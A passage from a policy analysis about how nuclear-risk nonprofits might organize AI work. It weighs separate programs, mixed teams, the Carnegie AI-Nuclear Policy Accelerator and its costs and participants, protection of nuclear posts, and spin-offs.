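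The risk argument gives the least support to stand-alone AI work. A nuclear organization may have an advantage in verification, crisis communication or unofficial talks with China, but it has no obvious one in deciding how to evaluate a chatbot or train an AI workforce. An organization with a broader science policy staff, such as FAS, may do that work well. But it should use money and staff that could not have gone to nuclear projects, because the work is unlikely to reduce nuclear risk enough to make up for what those projects would lose.

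### Ways of organizing AI work

No one appears to have published measurements of how the following arrangements affect an organization's nuclear work, so the case for each rests mainly on its design.

A separate AI program is the easiest to monitor because it has its own budget and staff. The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit concerned with new technology and security, has one. The site menu on its *Call for Applications* (2026) page lists work on chip exports and self-improving AI under that program, and work on AI in nuclear command under a center for strategic stability. Dividing the work by subject keeps AI-nuclear projects close to nuclear specialists. An organization that put everything with "AI" in the title into one program would probably get worse nuclear analysis and less reliable accounts of where the money went.

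Mixed teams address the translation problem more directly. FAS used one for its roundtable, and mixed pairs can also work across institutions. In answers collected by Carnegie Corporation of New York, Tom Weis of the Rhode Island School of Design and Alice Saltini, an AI expert at the James Martin Center, jointly warned that AI models can do well on benchmarks and still fail under unfamiliar conditions. But mixed teams use nuclear analysts' time and don't necessarily record it. An organization could fix this cheaply by charging the analysts' hours to the AI grant and using the money to cover their nuclear duties.

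Short technical training takes less time. The Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator teaches nuclear specialists about AI while they keep their jobs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026) describes a five-day course in the San Francisco Bay Area, monthly online seminars and small-group projects meant to produce usable policy tools. The first round runs from March to December 2026. Carnegie Corporation of New York gave $400,000 for the program and records the grant as lasting 24 months, with 25 to 30 participants a year. If the grant covers two full rounds, that is about $6,700 to $8,000 a person.

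The program also seems to take a modest amount of working time. If the seminars and projects take ten days on top of the five-day course, the first group of 26 will spend 390 working days on the program, or about 1.7 years of one person's work. Permanently transferring even one analyst would take up much more time over a few years.

However, few of the participants come from nonproliferation organizations. The Institute for Security and Technology lists their employers, which divide roughly as follows.

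| Employer | Participants |
|---|---|
| US military and Defense Department | 8 |
| US civilian agencies | 6 |
| National laboratories and weapons plants | 4 |
| Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center serving the government | 2 |
| NATO and the United Nations | 2 |
| Advocacy groups and think tanks | 2 |
| Universities | 1 |
| Philanthropy | 1 |

According to Carnegie's grant record, most nuclear experts in civil society and academia lack the technical fluency to assess AI's effects, yet only four of the 26 come from advocacy groups, think tanks, universities or philanthropy. Training officials may well do more to reduce nuclear risk, since they are closer to decisions, but it does less to build expertise at the organizations discussed here. One of the four is Patricia Jaworek, who directs NTI's nuclear policy program and is working on a study of nuclear weapons in space. If the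 training works as intended, NTI will gain some knowledge of AI without losing a nuclear specialist.

*On the Ground in Silicon Valley* (Mishra, 2026) recounts the five-day course the institute held in July. *Two Black Boxes* (Murphy, 2026), written afterward, stresses that AI developers and nuclear policymakers urgently need a shared understanding. Mishra and Murphy both work for the institute, and neither account measures what participants learned. The second round, open for applications until January 8, 2027, would be a good opportunity to test participants before and after the course. The institute could also compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place, and check a year later who had changed a policy or left nuclear work.

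Protecting nuclear posts would guard against dilution most directly. An organization could promise not to reassign a verification specialist's post or leave it vacant while hiring for AI. It would lose some flexibility, and the promise would mean little if the core support that pays for the post ran out. Existing programs protect careers more than posts. The Stanley Center's *Accelerator Initiative* invites early-career women and nonbinary people in nuclear weapons policy to its nuclear policy events for two years and pays their travel. Ploughshares' *Nuclear Futures Fellows* is also for people in the field, and its 2025 group included a program officer from NTI. These programs may help people stay in nuclear work, but they don't guarantee that an employer will keep paying their salaries.

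An organization could also spin its AI program off as a separate body. This would make most sense for stand-alone work that has grown large enough to take up much of the leaders' time. Nuclear analysts would no longer compete with the program for management attention, and donors could see exactly what they were paying for. But the nuclear staff would lose the AI program's contribution to the rent and any introductions it provided to officials and donors. There seems to be no documented case of a nuclear organization spinning off an AI program. An organization could first try a year of separate management in shared offices, which would be easier to undo than a full split.
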